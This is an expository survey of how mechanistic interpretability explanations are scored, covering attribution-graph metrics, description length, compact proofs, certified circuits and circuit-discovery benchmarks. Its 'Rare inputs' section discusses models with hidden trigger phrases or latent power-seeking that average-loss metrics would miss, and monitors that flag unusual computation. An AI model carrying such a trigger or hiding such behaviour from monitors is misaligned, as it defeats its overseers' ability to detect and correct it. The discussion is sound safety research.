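A high share for an autoencoder shows that its features are adequate building blocks, but not that anyone has found a circuit made of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, develops two shares for circuits. Its method draws an attribution graph of how a model produces its next token on a single prompt.

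The team first trains a cross-layer transcoder. This is a learned dictionary, like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the outputs of the model's MLPs from the residual stream instead of reconstructing activations. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible output tokens. Error nodes make up the difference between the transcoder's predictions and the MLPs' actual outputs. They have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to an error node ends there.

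Both scores measure how much influence passes through features instead of coming from error nodes:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. The inputs to each node now add up to 1.
2. Multiply the edges along a path to get the path's strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between two nodes to get the influence of one on the other. If A is the matrix of edges, the matrix of influences is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
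3. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths made up of features.
4. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, averaged over the nodes. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more.

Suppose the output depends on a chain of two features that leads back to one token of the prompt, and an error node supplies 10% of the input at each of the three steps. The completeness score is 90%, because every node gets 90% of its input from known sources. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. With ten steps, the completeness score would still be 90%, but the replacement score would be about 35%.

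Anthropic's comparison of a cross-layer transcoder with a separate transcoder for each layer shows the difference. A cross-layer feature can contribute directly to the MLP outputs of many later layers, which shortens the paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. The table gives the scores for another prompt, along with approximate results from *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders.

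| Graph | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, cross-layer transcoder, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Anthropic's 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders, same prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, CLT-Forge | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The last row comes from different models and prompts, so it does not show that CLT-Forge's transcoders are better. All the figures are for whole graphs, which researchers usually prune because they are too large to read. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 at the default setting, which gave 55 nodes, and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

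The names of the scores are not standard either. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs, has its own versions. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them as counting only the influence that passes through features a researcher has sorted into groups.

The absolute values in the first step can also make a graph look more complete than it is. Suppose three features contribute 10, −10 and 1 to an output, and an error node contributes 1. The output is 2, and half of it comes from the error node. But the absolute values add up to 22, so the error node's share is 1/22 and the features' share is about 95%.

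A high share does not mean the features could run the model by themselves. In Anthropic's 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When the team replaced all the MLPs with its predictions, without the error nodes, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of the test prompts. The test left out the easiest cases, using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in each layer become inputs to the next and can build up. For this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator, tests all its transcoders together instead of relying on the error in each layer.

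### Variance is not importance

The parts of an activation that vary most are not always the parts that matter for the model's behaviour. Suppose one signal in a layer encodes the topic of a text and has a variance of 99, while another determines which of two names the model outputs and has a variance of 1. A reconstruction that keeps only the first signal explains 99% of the variance but removes the information the model needs to output the right name.

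In practice, variance explained and loss are loosely related. *Decomposing the dark matter of sparse autoencoders* separates an autoencoder's error into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a part that it can't. The unpredictable part increased the model's loss in proportion to its size.

But changes to a transcoder can also move the scores in different directions. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their co-authors describe an attempt to train GPT-2's transcoders further so that the model's predictions would change less when they replaced the MLPs:

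| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance unexplained | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

After the extra training, the KL divergence improved by more than a third, the variance explained hardly changed, and the replacement score got slightly worse. Whether the training seemed to help, make little difference or do harm therefore depended on which metric was used.

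The review also reports that adding a direct linear connection to each per-layer transcoder reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the replacement score. It attributes this difference to the connection passing on errors from earlier layers as well as features. Passing on either lowers the reconstruction error, but only what comes from features counts towards the replacement score.

### The statistical objection

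Social scientists had a similar argument about R-squared decades ago. The political scientist Christopher Achen wrote in 1982 that "percentage of variance explained" had doubtful meaning but great rhetorical value, and later that explained variance "explains nothing". He pointed out that combining data from two different populations can raise R-squared without improving understanding of either.

Suppose an activation averages −10 on legal texts and +10 on recipes, with a variance of 1 within each group. An explanation that outputs −10 for every legal text and +10 for every recipe explains 99% of the variance over an equal mixture (100 out of 101). But it explains none of the variation among legal texts or among recipes, which is where most of the interesting computation might be. Researchers can show this by reporting the share explained within each group as well as the total.

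The word "explained" is also misleading, because R-squared measures prediction. If one cause drives two effects, either effect can predict the other perfectly without producing it. Similarly, a feature can help predict an activation without playing any part in the computation. This objection applies less to loss recovered, because the researcher inserts the reconstruction into the model and checks whether later layers can use it. However, loss recovered scores the features as a set and does not show what any one of them does.

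### Rare inputs

An average can hide a failure on the inputs that matter most. Suppose a model has a hidden trigger phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and an explanation that leaves it out has 10 nats more loss on that token. This raises the average loss by 0.0001 nats. If the baseline loss is 4 nats above the model's, the explanation still recovers 99.9975% of that difference.

For AI safety, the worst case is a model that acts as a helpful assistant except in situations where it could seize power. The explanation that it is a helpful assistant would account for practically all of its loss on ordinary text. A researcher using this kind of score to rule out such a model would need test inputs that include the dangerous situations, and may not know what they are.

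Some researchers reply that explaining 99.9% of a language model's loss in terms people understand, and confirming the explanation with a test like causal scrubbing, would reveal almost everything the model learned in training. A model that acted only when an opportunity arose would probably have to check for one often, so the relevant machinery would be active on ordinary inputs too. This is plausible for a model that constantly reasons about its situation. It is less convincing for a planted trigger phrase, which might require only a detector that stays inactive until the phrase appears. No explanation of a large language model has come close to accounting for 99.9% of its loss.

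Another reply is that the explanation need not cover the rare behaviour. If it describes how the model normally works, a monitor can raise an alarm when the model produces an output in some other way. The share explained then measures how well the explanation covers normal behaviour, which determines how often the monitor would raise false alarms.

### Comparing methods and flagging prompts

Ameisen and colleagues use their scores to track improvements in their dictionaries and to find prompts that the method explains badly, rather than as fundamental quantities to optimise. Some of the objections matter less for these purposes. A baseline that inflates every score equally does not change which of two methods scores higher, and a score for each prompt can reveal a failure that an average would hide.

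One of their examples is a request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. The model refuses it, but almost all the nodes at the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace where the refusal comes from. A low score on such a prompt is a useful warning that the features are missing something.

Some evidence also suggests that the influences behind the scores reflect what happens in the model. When the team ablated features, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. One layer after an intervention, the changes predicted by the graphs pointed in a similar direction to the actual changes (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

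A high score is a less reliable sign that the graph has captured the important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" feeding into the answer, but not why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed when they build a graph, so the missing step creates no error node and lowers neither score.

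## Information, description length and proof as measures

R-squared suits quantities that vary by degree, such as activations. When a model has to choose between alternatives, as GPT-2 small does between two names, information theory offers a similar score. It uses entropy, the average number of bits it takes to report an outcome with the best possible code:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

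### Predicting the model's choices

Let D be the model's answer and E the explanation's prediction of it. The conditional entropy H(D | E) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who knows the prediction. The explanation captures this share of the information in the model's decisions:

1 − H(D | E) / H(D).

Statisticians call this ratio the uncertainty coefficient. It is 0 if the prediction gives no information about the answer and 1 if the prediction fully determines the answer.

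GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of IOI sentences. If we record each answer only as the right or the wrong name, the entropy is

H(D) = −0.993 log₂ 0.993 − 0.007 log₂ 0.007 ≈ 0.06 bits.

An explanation that always predicts the right name agrees with the model 99.3% of the time. But because its prediction never changes, it can't help identify which sentences the model gets wrong. H(D | E) is still 0.06 bits, so the share captured is 0.

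The score can separate circuits that have almost the same rate of agreement. The agreement rates that *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* found for the published IOI circuit, with and without the 63 restored parts, imply the following shares:

| Prediction | Agreement with the model | Share of information captured |
|---|---|---|
| Always the right name | 99.1% | 0% |
| Published circuit | 98.6% | 5% |
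| Published circuit with 63 restored parts | 98.7% | 46% |

The result depends heavily on how we record the answers. Suppose we note whether the model chose the first or the second name in the sentence, and each is right half the time. The entropy is now about 1 bit, and the rule "always the right name" captures 94% of it. Recording answers this way tests whether an explanation predicts which name the model picks, while the earlier way tests whether it predicts the model's mistakes. Researchers have to decide which of these the explanation should predict.

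The score also has two weaknesses. A prediction that is always the opposite of the model's answer captures 100% of the information, because anyone can reverse it, so researchers should report the rate of agreement as well. A list of the model's answer to every test sentence also captures 100%, but it explains nothing. To rule out such a list, a score has to include a penalty for the length of the explanation.

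### Accuracy and simplicity in one currency

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits it takes to state it, plus the number it takes to correct its mistakes:

total length = L(explanation) + L(behaviour | explanation).

Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total of two lengths: the bits needed to describe the explanation, and the bits needed to describe the data given that explanation. Because both are measured in bits, nobody has to decide separately how much extra accuracy justifies adding a component.

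Suppose two people have the same 100,000 IOI sentences, and one wants to tell the other which name GPT-2 small prefers in each. Without an explanation, this takes about 100,000 bits. Stating the rule "choose the name that isn't the subject of the last clause" might take 500 bits, and correcting its mistakes takes about 6,000 more (0.06 bits per sentence). A more detailed explanation might take 4,500 bits to state and need half as many bits for corrections. The totals are 6,500 and 7,500 bits, so the simple rule is better. For a million sentences, the totals are 60,500 and 34,500 bits, so the detailed explanation is better. The best level of detail therefore depends on how much behaviour the explanation has to cover.

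The 500 bits depend on the language used to describe the circuit. A language with a single word for the whole IOI circuit could describe it in almost no bits. However, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one into the other. This amount is relatively small when the behaviour is extensive, but for a single circuit the translator could easily be longer than the explanation. Researchers can still compare explanations if they fix the language in advance, but a small difference in length means little.

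### Sparse autoencoders as codes

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the minimum description length principle to sparse autoencoders, treating their features as a code for communicating a network's activations. A message describing one activation must encode which features are active, how strongly, and the remaining error.

An invented example shows how this differs from counting active features. Suppose one dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active on a typical token, and another has about a million, of which 40 are active. Both leave the same error. The second is better by the usual measure of sparsity, but picking out one feature takes 14 bits in the first dictionary and about 20 in the second. With 8 bits for each feature's strength, a message takes 50 × (14 + 8) = 1,100 bits with the first dictionary and about 40 × (20 + 8) =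 1,120 with the second.

The sender also has to transmit the dictionary once. If each feature is a list of 768 numbers at 8 bits each, the small dictionary takes about 100 million bits and the large one about 6.4 billion. Description length penalises a dictionary with a separate feature for every activation, because such a dictionary would be as long as the data itself.

### Splitting a network's parameters into simple parts

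Other researchers look for short descriptions of a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. In 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced such a method, with the stated aim of minimising "mechanistic description length". They reason that a network uses only some of its parameters on any one input, so a description of what it does on that input needs to mention only those, and should divide them into parts that are each as simple as possible.

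Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire. They express each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, plus a remainder that makes the sum exact. A second network estimates how important each piece is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training favours solutions in which few pieces are important and the language model's output stays the same when the others are wholly or partly removed.

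The output must stay the same when unimportant pieces are removed in any combination. In the earlier network that outputs s + p − n, p and n cancel, but both count as important because removing either one alone changes the output. Testing every combination is infeasible, so training uses random combinations and also searches for those that change the output most. It penalises the number of pieces in use and how often each is used, as a substitute for measuring description length in bits.

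The model has 67 million parameters and four layers. The method made about 10,000 pieces that are ever in use, of which an average of 205 are important at any one token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports the loss in several conditions and the share of the model's training computation that would have been enough to reach the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Equivalent share of training computation |
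|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The short description therefore loses much of what the model learned. The harmful combinations are a bigger problem. After 20 steps of searching for one, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues add that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable.

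In the new method's favour, the number of pieces it used hardly changed when it had up to four times as many available. Transcoders instead split their features into narrower ones when given larger dictionaries. The new method also did less damage than transcoders at the same sparsity, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods were trained on the same objectives.

One of the study's examples shows how much the length of an explanation depends on the test it has to pass. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the smallest set of pieces that predicts "her", first without testing harmful combinations and then with such tests. The first search found 6 pieces and the second found 150. These are the probabilities of "her" with each set:

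| Treatment of the other pieces | 6 pieces | 150 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Partly removed at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Removed in the most harmful combination found | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to follow. Four carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. The six also predict "her" after "The lady lost". But they don't suppress the other parts of the model that would predict different words, and something in the full network evidently does.

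Bushnaq and colleagues regard the six-piece account as unfaithful and suspect that much of the existing circuit research has the same problem. Their worry is reasonable for anyone who wants to know everything that influences the prediction. But even the 150 pieces don't fully pass the test, which searches for the most harmful combination. That search can push a network into states it never reaches on real text, so failing the test doesn't show that the six pieces play a different role in normal use.

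### The part of the cost that depends on the reader

A computer can count pieces and bits, but a reader also has to connect the pieces to ideas they already understand. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give this work its own term. Their compositional description length is

L = L(representation) + L(interpretation).

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe how the network's parts connect and what each one computes. It depends only on the network and on how the researcher divides it. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to say what those computations mean in terms the reader understands, so it varies with the reader's knowledge and goals. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the shortest version of the explanation is no longer than the sum of the two.

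Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits to describe as a single block and 200 bits to interpret. Dividing it into ten parts of 40 bits each, with 100 bits for the connections, shortens the description to 500 bits. If interpreting the ten parts takes 600 bits, the total falls from 1,200 to 1,100, so the division improves the explanation. If it takes 800, the total rises to 1,300, and the explanation is worse even though the description is shorter. Very fine divisions can also make the description itself longer, because describing the connections takes more bits than the simpler parts save.

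Gauderis and colleagues treat errors differently from the usual two-part code. They set a limit on how large the errors may be and look for the least complex explanation within it. They do this because an interpretability researcher has the whole network, while a scientist who studies noisy data never sees the true process. The limit applies to every part the explanation covers, so a reader must be able to reconstruct what each part computes to within the permitted error. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" would be true and short but would fail this test.

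Separating the two costs shows why a short explanation can be hard to understand. A compressed file, for example, is shorter than the text it encodes, but people can't read it. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of replacing parts that match human concepts linearly with fewer parts that match them non-linearly. They nevertheless conjecture that compression usually helps, because the regularities that a successful model exploits are often ones that people use too.

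They also prove that compression always helps if the code gives shorter descriptions to more interpretable networks. But to design such a code, a researcher would already have to know what readers find easy. The paper concentrates on reducing the representation cost and describes the interpretation cost as less explored, so no one can yet calculate the total for two competing circuits.

### How short a complete explanation can be

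Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a lower limit on the length of an explanation that is completely faithful. For questions X and correct answers Y from any distribution,

E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)] + c.

Here E is an average over the questions and answers, and Q(Y | X) is the probability that the AI system gives the correct answer. The explanation's length ℓ is its number of characters times the most bits any character needs. C(Y | X) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the answer, the length of the shortest program that outputs Y given X. The constant c doesn't depend on the AI system, the questions or the answers. If the system predicts complex answers well, the first term is small and the right-hand side is large, so the explanation has to be long.

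The proof uses the explanation as part of a program. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer calculate the probability of every possible answer, and so encode the correct answer in about −log Q(Y | X) bits. The explanation and the encoded answer together produce the answer from the question, so their combined length can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The extra logarithm accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

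The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The AI system is a computable function, possibly with random numbers among its inputs.
- A fixed program can calculate the system's output probabilities from the explanation to any desired precision. This is what Suzuki and Wang mean by complete faithfulness.
- An explanation has to be short to be interpretable, because people can read and remember only so much. Suzuki and Wang don't assume that every short explanation is interpretable.
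- Programs may take any amount of time to run.

They conclude that an AI system in a complex environment can't perform well and also have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. They argue that complete faithfulness is the requirement to give up in most applications.

The theorem sets only a weak limit on the explanation of a single response. A program can always contain the answer and print it, so C(Y | X) is at most slightly more than the length of the answer, and the theorem never requires the explanation to be much longer than the response. The limit is stronger when one explanation has to cover many unrelated facts. If we treat a million factual questions as one long input, and each answer has 20 bits of complexity, a system that answers them all correctly needs an explanation of about 20 million bits. The limit is also weaker when many wordings of an answer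 are equally good, because even an excellent model gives each one a low probability, which makes the first term large.

For circuits, the theorem mainly supports researchers' existing practice of explaining one behaviour at a time. The rule for the IOI task can be short because choosing between two names is simple. The theorem doesn't apply to explanations that are only approximately faithful, which include every circuit explanation of a language model discussed so far. Suzuki and Wang leave that case to future work.

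### Compact proofs

The methods above measure mistakes on a sample of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to prove a lower bound on the model's average accuracy over all the inputs in a task. They judge the explanation by how short a proof it allows and how close the bound is to the true accuracy.

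At one extreme, a proof runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but requires the most computation. At the other, a proof requires no computation but shows only that the accuracy is at least 0. An explanation can lead to a proof between these extremes by showing which inputs can stand for many others and which parts of the model have little effect. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to check it for a particular model.

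Such a proof resembles a severe form of ablation, because it must assume the worst possible values for any part of the model that the explanation doesn't cover.

The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and they averaged 99.92% accuracy. In these models, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number increases by 1, it receives about 3.4 times as much attention. The team wrote 102 proof strategies, from one that ignores this explanation and runs the model on every input to others that use all of it. Four of them show the range:

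| Strategy | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | about 2 million | 31.6% |

The second strategy is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. In the model, the attention head and a direct path from input to output contribute separately. The strategy uses this structure to show that if the model is right on these simpler sequences, it is also right on the others. The shorter proofs depend on more of the explanation and prove much less.

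Gross and colleagues also found evidence that the second measure reflects faithfulness. Several strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of each number. Across the 151 models, these strategies generally proved a higher accuracy where that assumption was closer to the truth, with proofs of the same length.

But a low bound doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Removing the part of attention that depends on a number's position left the models' accuracy practically unchanged, so in practice this part is harmless noise, but a proof has to allow for many such small errors adding up in the worst way. When the team simplified each of the matrices behind the attention calculation separately, the limit they could prove on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short reason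 why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem will get worse in deeper networks.

The score also depends partly on the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick, the strategy that proved 70.2% proves only 34.9% in about the same number of operations. But the trick relies on knowing which parts of the model vary little, so some of the difference reflects understanding. Since length and tightness are in different units, the method doesn't determine whether a short proof of 70% is better than a long proof of 95%.

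*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing explanations from any source, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It also cites later studies by Wu, Jaburi and their colleagues. Wu's team applied the approach to networks that learn group operations, such as working out the combined effect of two rearrangements. These networks are still small, and their task is precisely defined. To prove that a language model is accurate, someone would first have to define the right answer for every input, which is easy when the task is finding the largest of four numbers but hard for ordinary text.

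### Circuits with a certificate

A proof can also show that a circuit matches its model over a whole range of inputs, whether or not the model's outputs are correct. Hadad and colleagues do this with a neural network verifier, a program that calculates limits on a network's outputs for all inputs in a region. They join the model and the circuit into one network and use the verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance.

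They certify two kinds of region. The first is the set of input images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount in every pixel. The second is a set of replacement values. The image stays fixed, and the parts outside the circuit may take any values they would take together on some image in the region. This removes the choice between zero, mean and resample ablation, though the researcher still has to choose the region.

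Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four small vision networks, with three images for each circuit. They compared the certified circuits with circuits from the same search when it checked only the three images. Both searches used zero ablation in the first experiment:

| Task | Parts in the network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that pass over the whole region | Certified circuit | Time to find certified circuit |
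|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits all pass by construction and are only slightly larger than those found by the ordinary search, which took less than half a second. The ordinary search's failures are striking because a person can hardly see the difference between images in such small regions, and because the tolerance was fairly generous, at 2 logits for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs.

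In the test of replacement values, 58% of the zero-ablation circuits and 56% of the mean-ablation circuits for digits passed over the whole region. The certified circuits were smaller, averaging 17 neurons compared with 20 for zero ablation and 19 for mean ablation. For the photographs, the certified circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters under a strict tolerance of 0.1 logits, and each took about 90 minutes to find. The verifier ran out of time on 31% of the checks of the ordinary circuits for the photographs, and the percentages exclude those checks.

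A certificate covers only a region of inputs around three particular images, so a certified circuit for the digit 7 may fail on a 7 in different handwriting. Widening the region makes the circuit larger. For digits, making the region five times as wide in every pixel raised the average circuit size from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. Verifiers can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues name transformers among the major remaining challenges. Text adds another difficulty because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can.

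Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee that does extend to GPT-2 small. It concerns the choice of examples used to find a circuit. They run an ordinary search many times, each time deleting a random selection of the examples, and record how often each component appears. A component is certified as in the circuit if the estimated chance of its appearing exceeds a threshold τ, and certified as out if the chance of its being absent does. They leave undecided components out of the circuit. With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the certified decisions stay the same after any r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

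r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the chance of deleting each example. If p and τ are both 0.9, the guarantee covers four changes. If p is 0.5, it covers none, so the searches have to work with a small fraction of the examples.

The method can use any search algorithm and scales better than verification because it doesn't use the model's internals. On the language tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, its circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than those from the ordinary search, with the same or higher accuracy. It certifies only that the choice of components is stable, so it would also certify a search that reliably picked the wrong components.

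## Known mechanisms, benchmarks and statistical tests

A score such as 87% is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Some researchers build networks whose mechanism they know and check whether a method finds it. Others run many methods on the same tasks and score them the same way, or set a pass mark that any circuit has to reach.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program, written in the language RASP, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that work on each position separately into MLPs, and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

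One of their programs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP writes 1 at every position that holds an "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages these values. The other two layers do nothing. The correct circuit is therefore known from the program.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other search methods on the "x" model and on one that reverses its input. None of the three fully recovered the reference circuits, but Miller and colleagues traced the failures to the way the test was set up. Conmy's team had counted an edge as part of the circuit if the model needed it under zero ablation, while the search methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. In the "x" model, the two kinds of ablation give different results for the edge from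 the input to the attention head. The head takes only token positions from this edge. Zero ablation deletes them, but resample ablation changes nothing because they are the same for every input.

Two of the methods also scored nodes instead of edges. Conmy's team converted the node scores to circuits by keeping every edge between two important nodes, which can wrongly include edges that don't matter. Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuits with resample ablation and made both methods score edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly.

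These models are tiny, so perfect recovery is weak evidence of how well the methods would do on a language model. More importantly, even complete knowledge of a program doesn't determine one correct circuit, because a researcher also has to decide whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

### Networks trained to follow a known algorithm

Compiled models are also much more simply structured than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own part of the residual stream. Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions, so their features overlap.

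In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make more realistic networks that still have a known circuit. They assigned each variable of a known algorithm to a component of a new network, then trained the network with interchange interventions until swapping a component's value had the same effect as swapping the corresponding variable's value in the algorithm.

If this training never swaps the unassigned components, they can still respond to the input. For example, one component might compute 3x + 2 as assigned, while two others add x and −x to the output. These additions cancel, so the answer is right and swaps of the assigned component work as expected. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap unassigned components during training and penalise any change in the output. In this example, swapping either of the extra components alone would change the answer.

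InterpBench contains 86 such networks, of which 85 follow small compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until every swap had the expected effect on held-out inputs. Their weights resemble those of an ordinary trained network much more closely than a compiled model's weights do. However, an unassigned component can still add a constant to the output, so zero ablation may again give results that don't match the reference circuit.

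On these networks, ACDC clearly outperformed Subnetwork Probing, a method that learns which nodes to keep. In Conmy's earlier tests, there was no clear difference between the two. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that such results carry over to ordinary networks. For 11 tasks, they compared a compiled model, an InterpBench-style model and an ordinarily trained one. They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the accuracy. The ordinary model's pattern of accuracy was consistently closer to the InterpBench-style model's than to the compiled model's. This suggests that ACDC behaves similarly in the ordinary and InterpBench-style models, but not that it finds the right circuit in the ordinary model, whose true circuit is unknown.

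Circuits in ordinarily trained models may also be harder to recover, because InterpBench's training discourages backup heads. If a backup head took over whenever a name mover's value was swapped, the output would no longer change as the algorithm requires. InterpBench's simplified IOI circuit has a duplicate-token head, an S-inhibition head and a name mover, but no backup or negative name movers. A method could recover this circuit perfectly and still miss the backup and negative name movers in GPT-2 small, which have caused the most difficulty.

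### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare methods on ordinary language models. The benchmark has four tasks:

- **IOI:** choosing the right name.
- **Arithmetic:** adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits.
- **Simple multiple choice:** picking the colour of an object when the question states the colour.
- **ARC:** answering multiple-choice school science questions, with separate easy and challenge sets.

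The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Every prompt comes with fixed altered versions, called counterfactual inputs, which supply the replacement values for ablation. For a multiple-choice question, the altered version might list the options in a different order or label them with different letters. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses private test data. In the IOI task, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

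The causal variable track, one of two in MIB, tests claims about where a model stores a variable from a proposed algorithm, and scores them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). In one example, the variable records whether adding the units digits produces a carry, as it does in 17 + 25 but not in 30 + 47. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but swaps in the carry variable from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

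The circuit track asks for circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. Let f(k) be the normalised faithfulness ratio of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges. MIB summarises the whole curve with two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk  and  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. CPR is meant for finding helpful parts, and CMD for finding every part that has an effect.

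If no circuit scores above 1, CMD is simply 1 − CPR and the two scores give the same ranking. They can disagree when circuits overshoot, as an invented example shows:

| Method | Faithfulness ratio at each size | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 below 1% of edges, then 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| B | 0 below 10% of edges, then 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0 below 1% of edges, 1.5 up to 50%, then 1 | 1.24 | 0.26 |

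Method C is the best by CPR and the worst by CMD.

A useless method gets a CMD below 1 because the whole model always scores 1 and the next-largest circuit in the calculation has half the edges. If every circuit up to that size scores 0, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the remaining half, which gives a CMD of 0.75. Mueller and colleagues' random rankings of edges scored between 0.68 and 0.75.

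### Results on MIB

One version of EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Its CMD was at most 0.04 on the IOI task in all four models, but it was 0.22 for Llama on the harder science questions. Methods that choose whole nodes did poorly, probably because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges.

Searches that used counterfactual inputs generally did better than searches that used mean ablation. For EAP on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual inputs and 0.28 with mean ablation. But MIB's final test also uses counterfactual inputs, so the difference may show only that a search does best when its ablation matches the test, as Miller and colleagues found with compiled models.

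Mueller and colleagues also trained an InterpBench-style network with a known IOI circuit. They measured how often a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranked above a randomly chosen edge from outside it, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. Their results allow a direct comparison between a built network and two trained ones:

| Method | Known circuit: edge ranking (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI: CMD (lower is better) |
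|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| EAP, counterfactual inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
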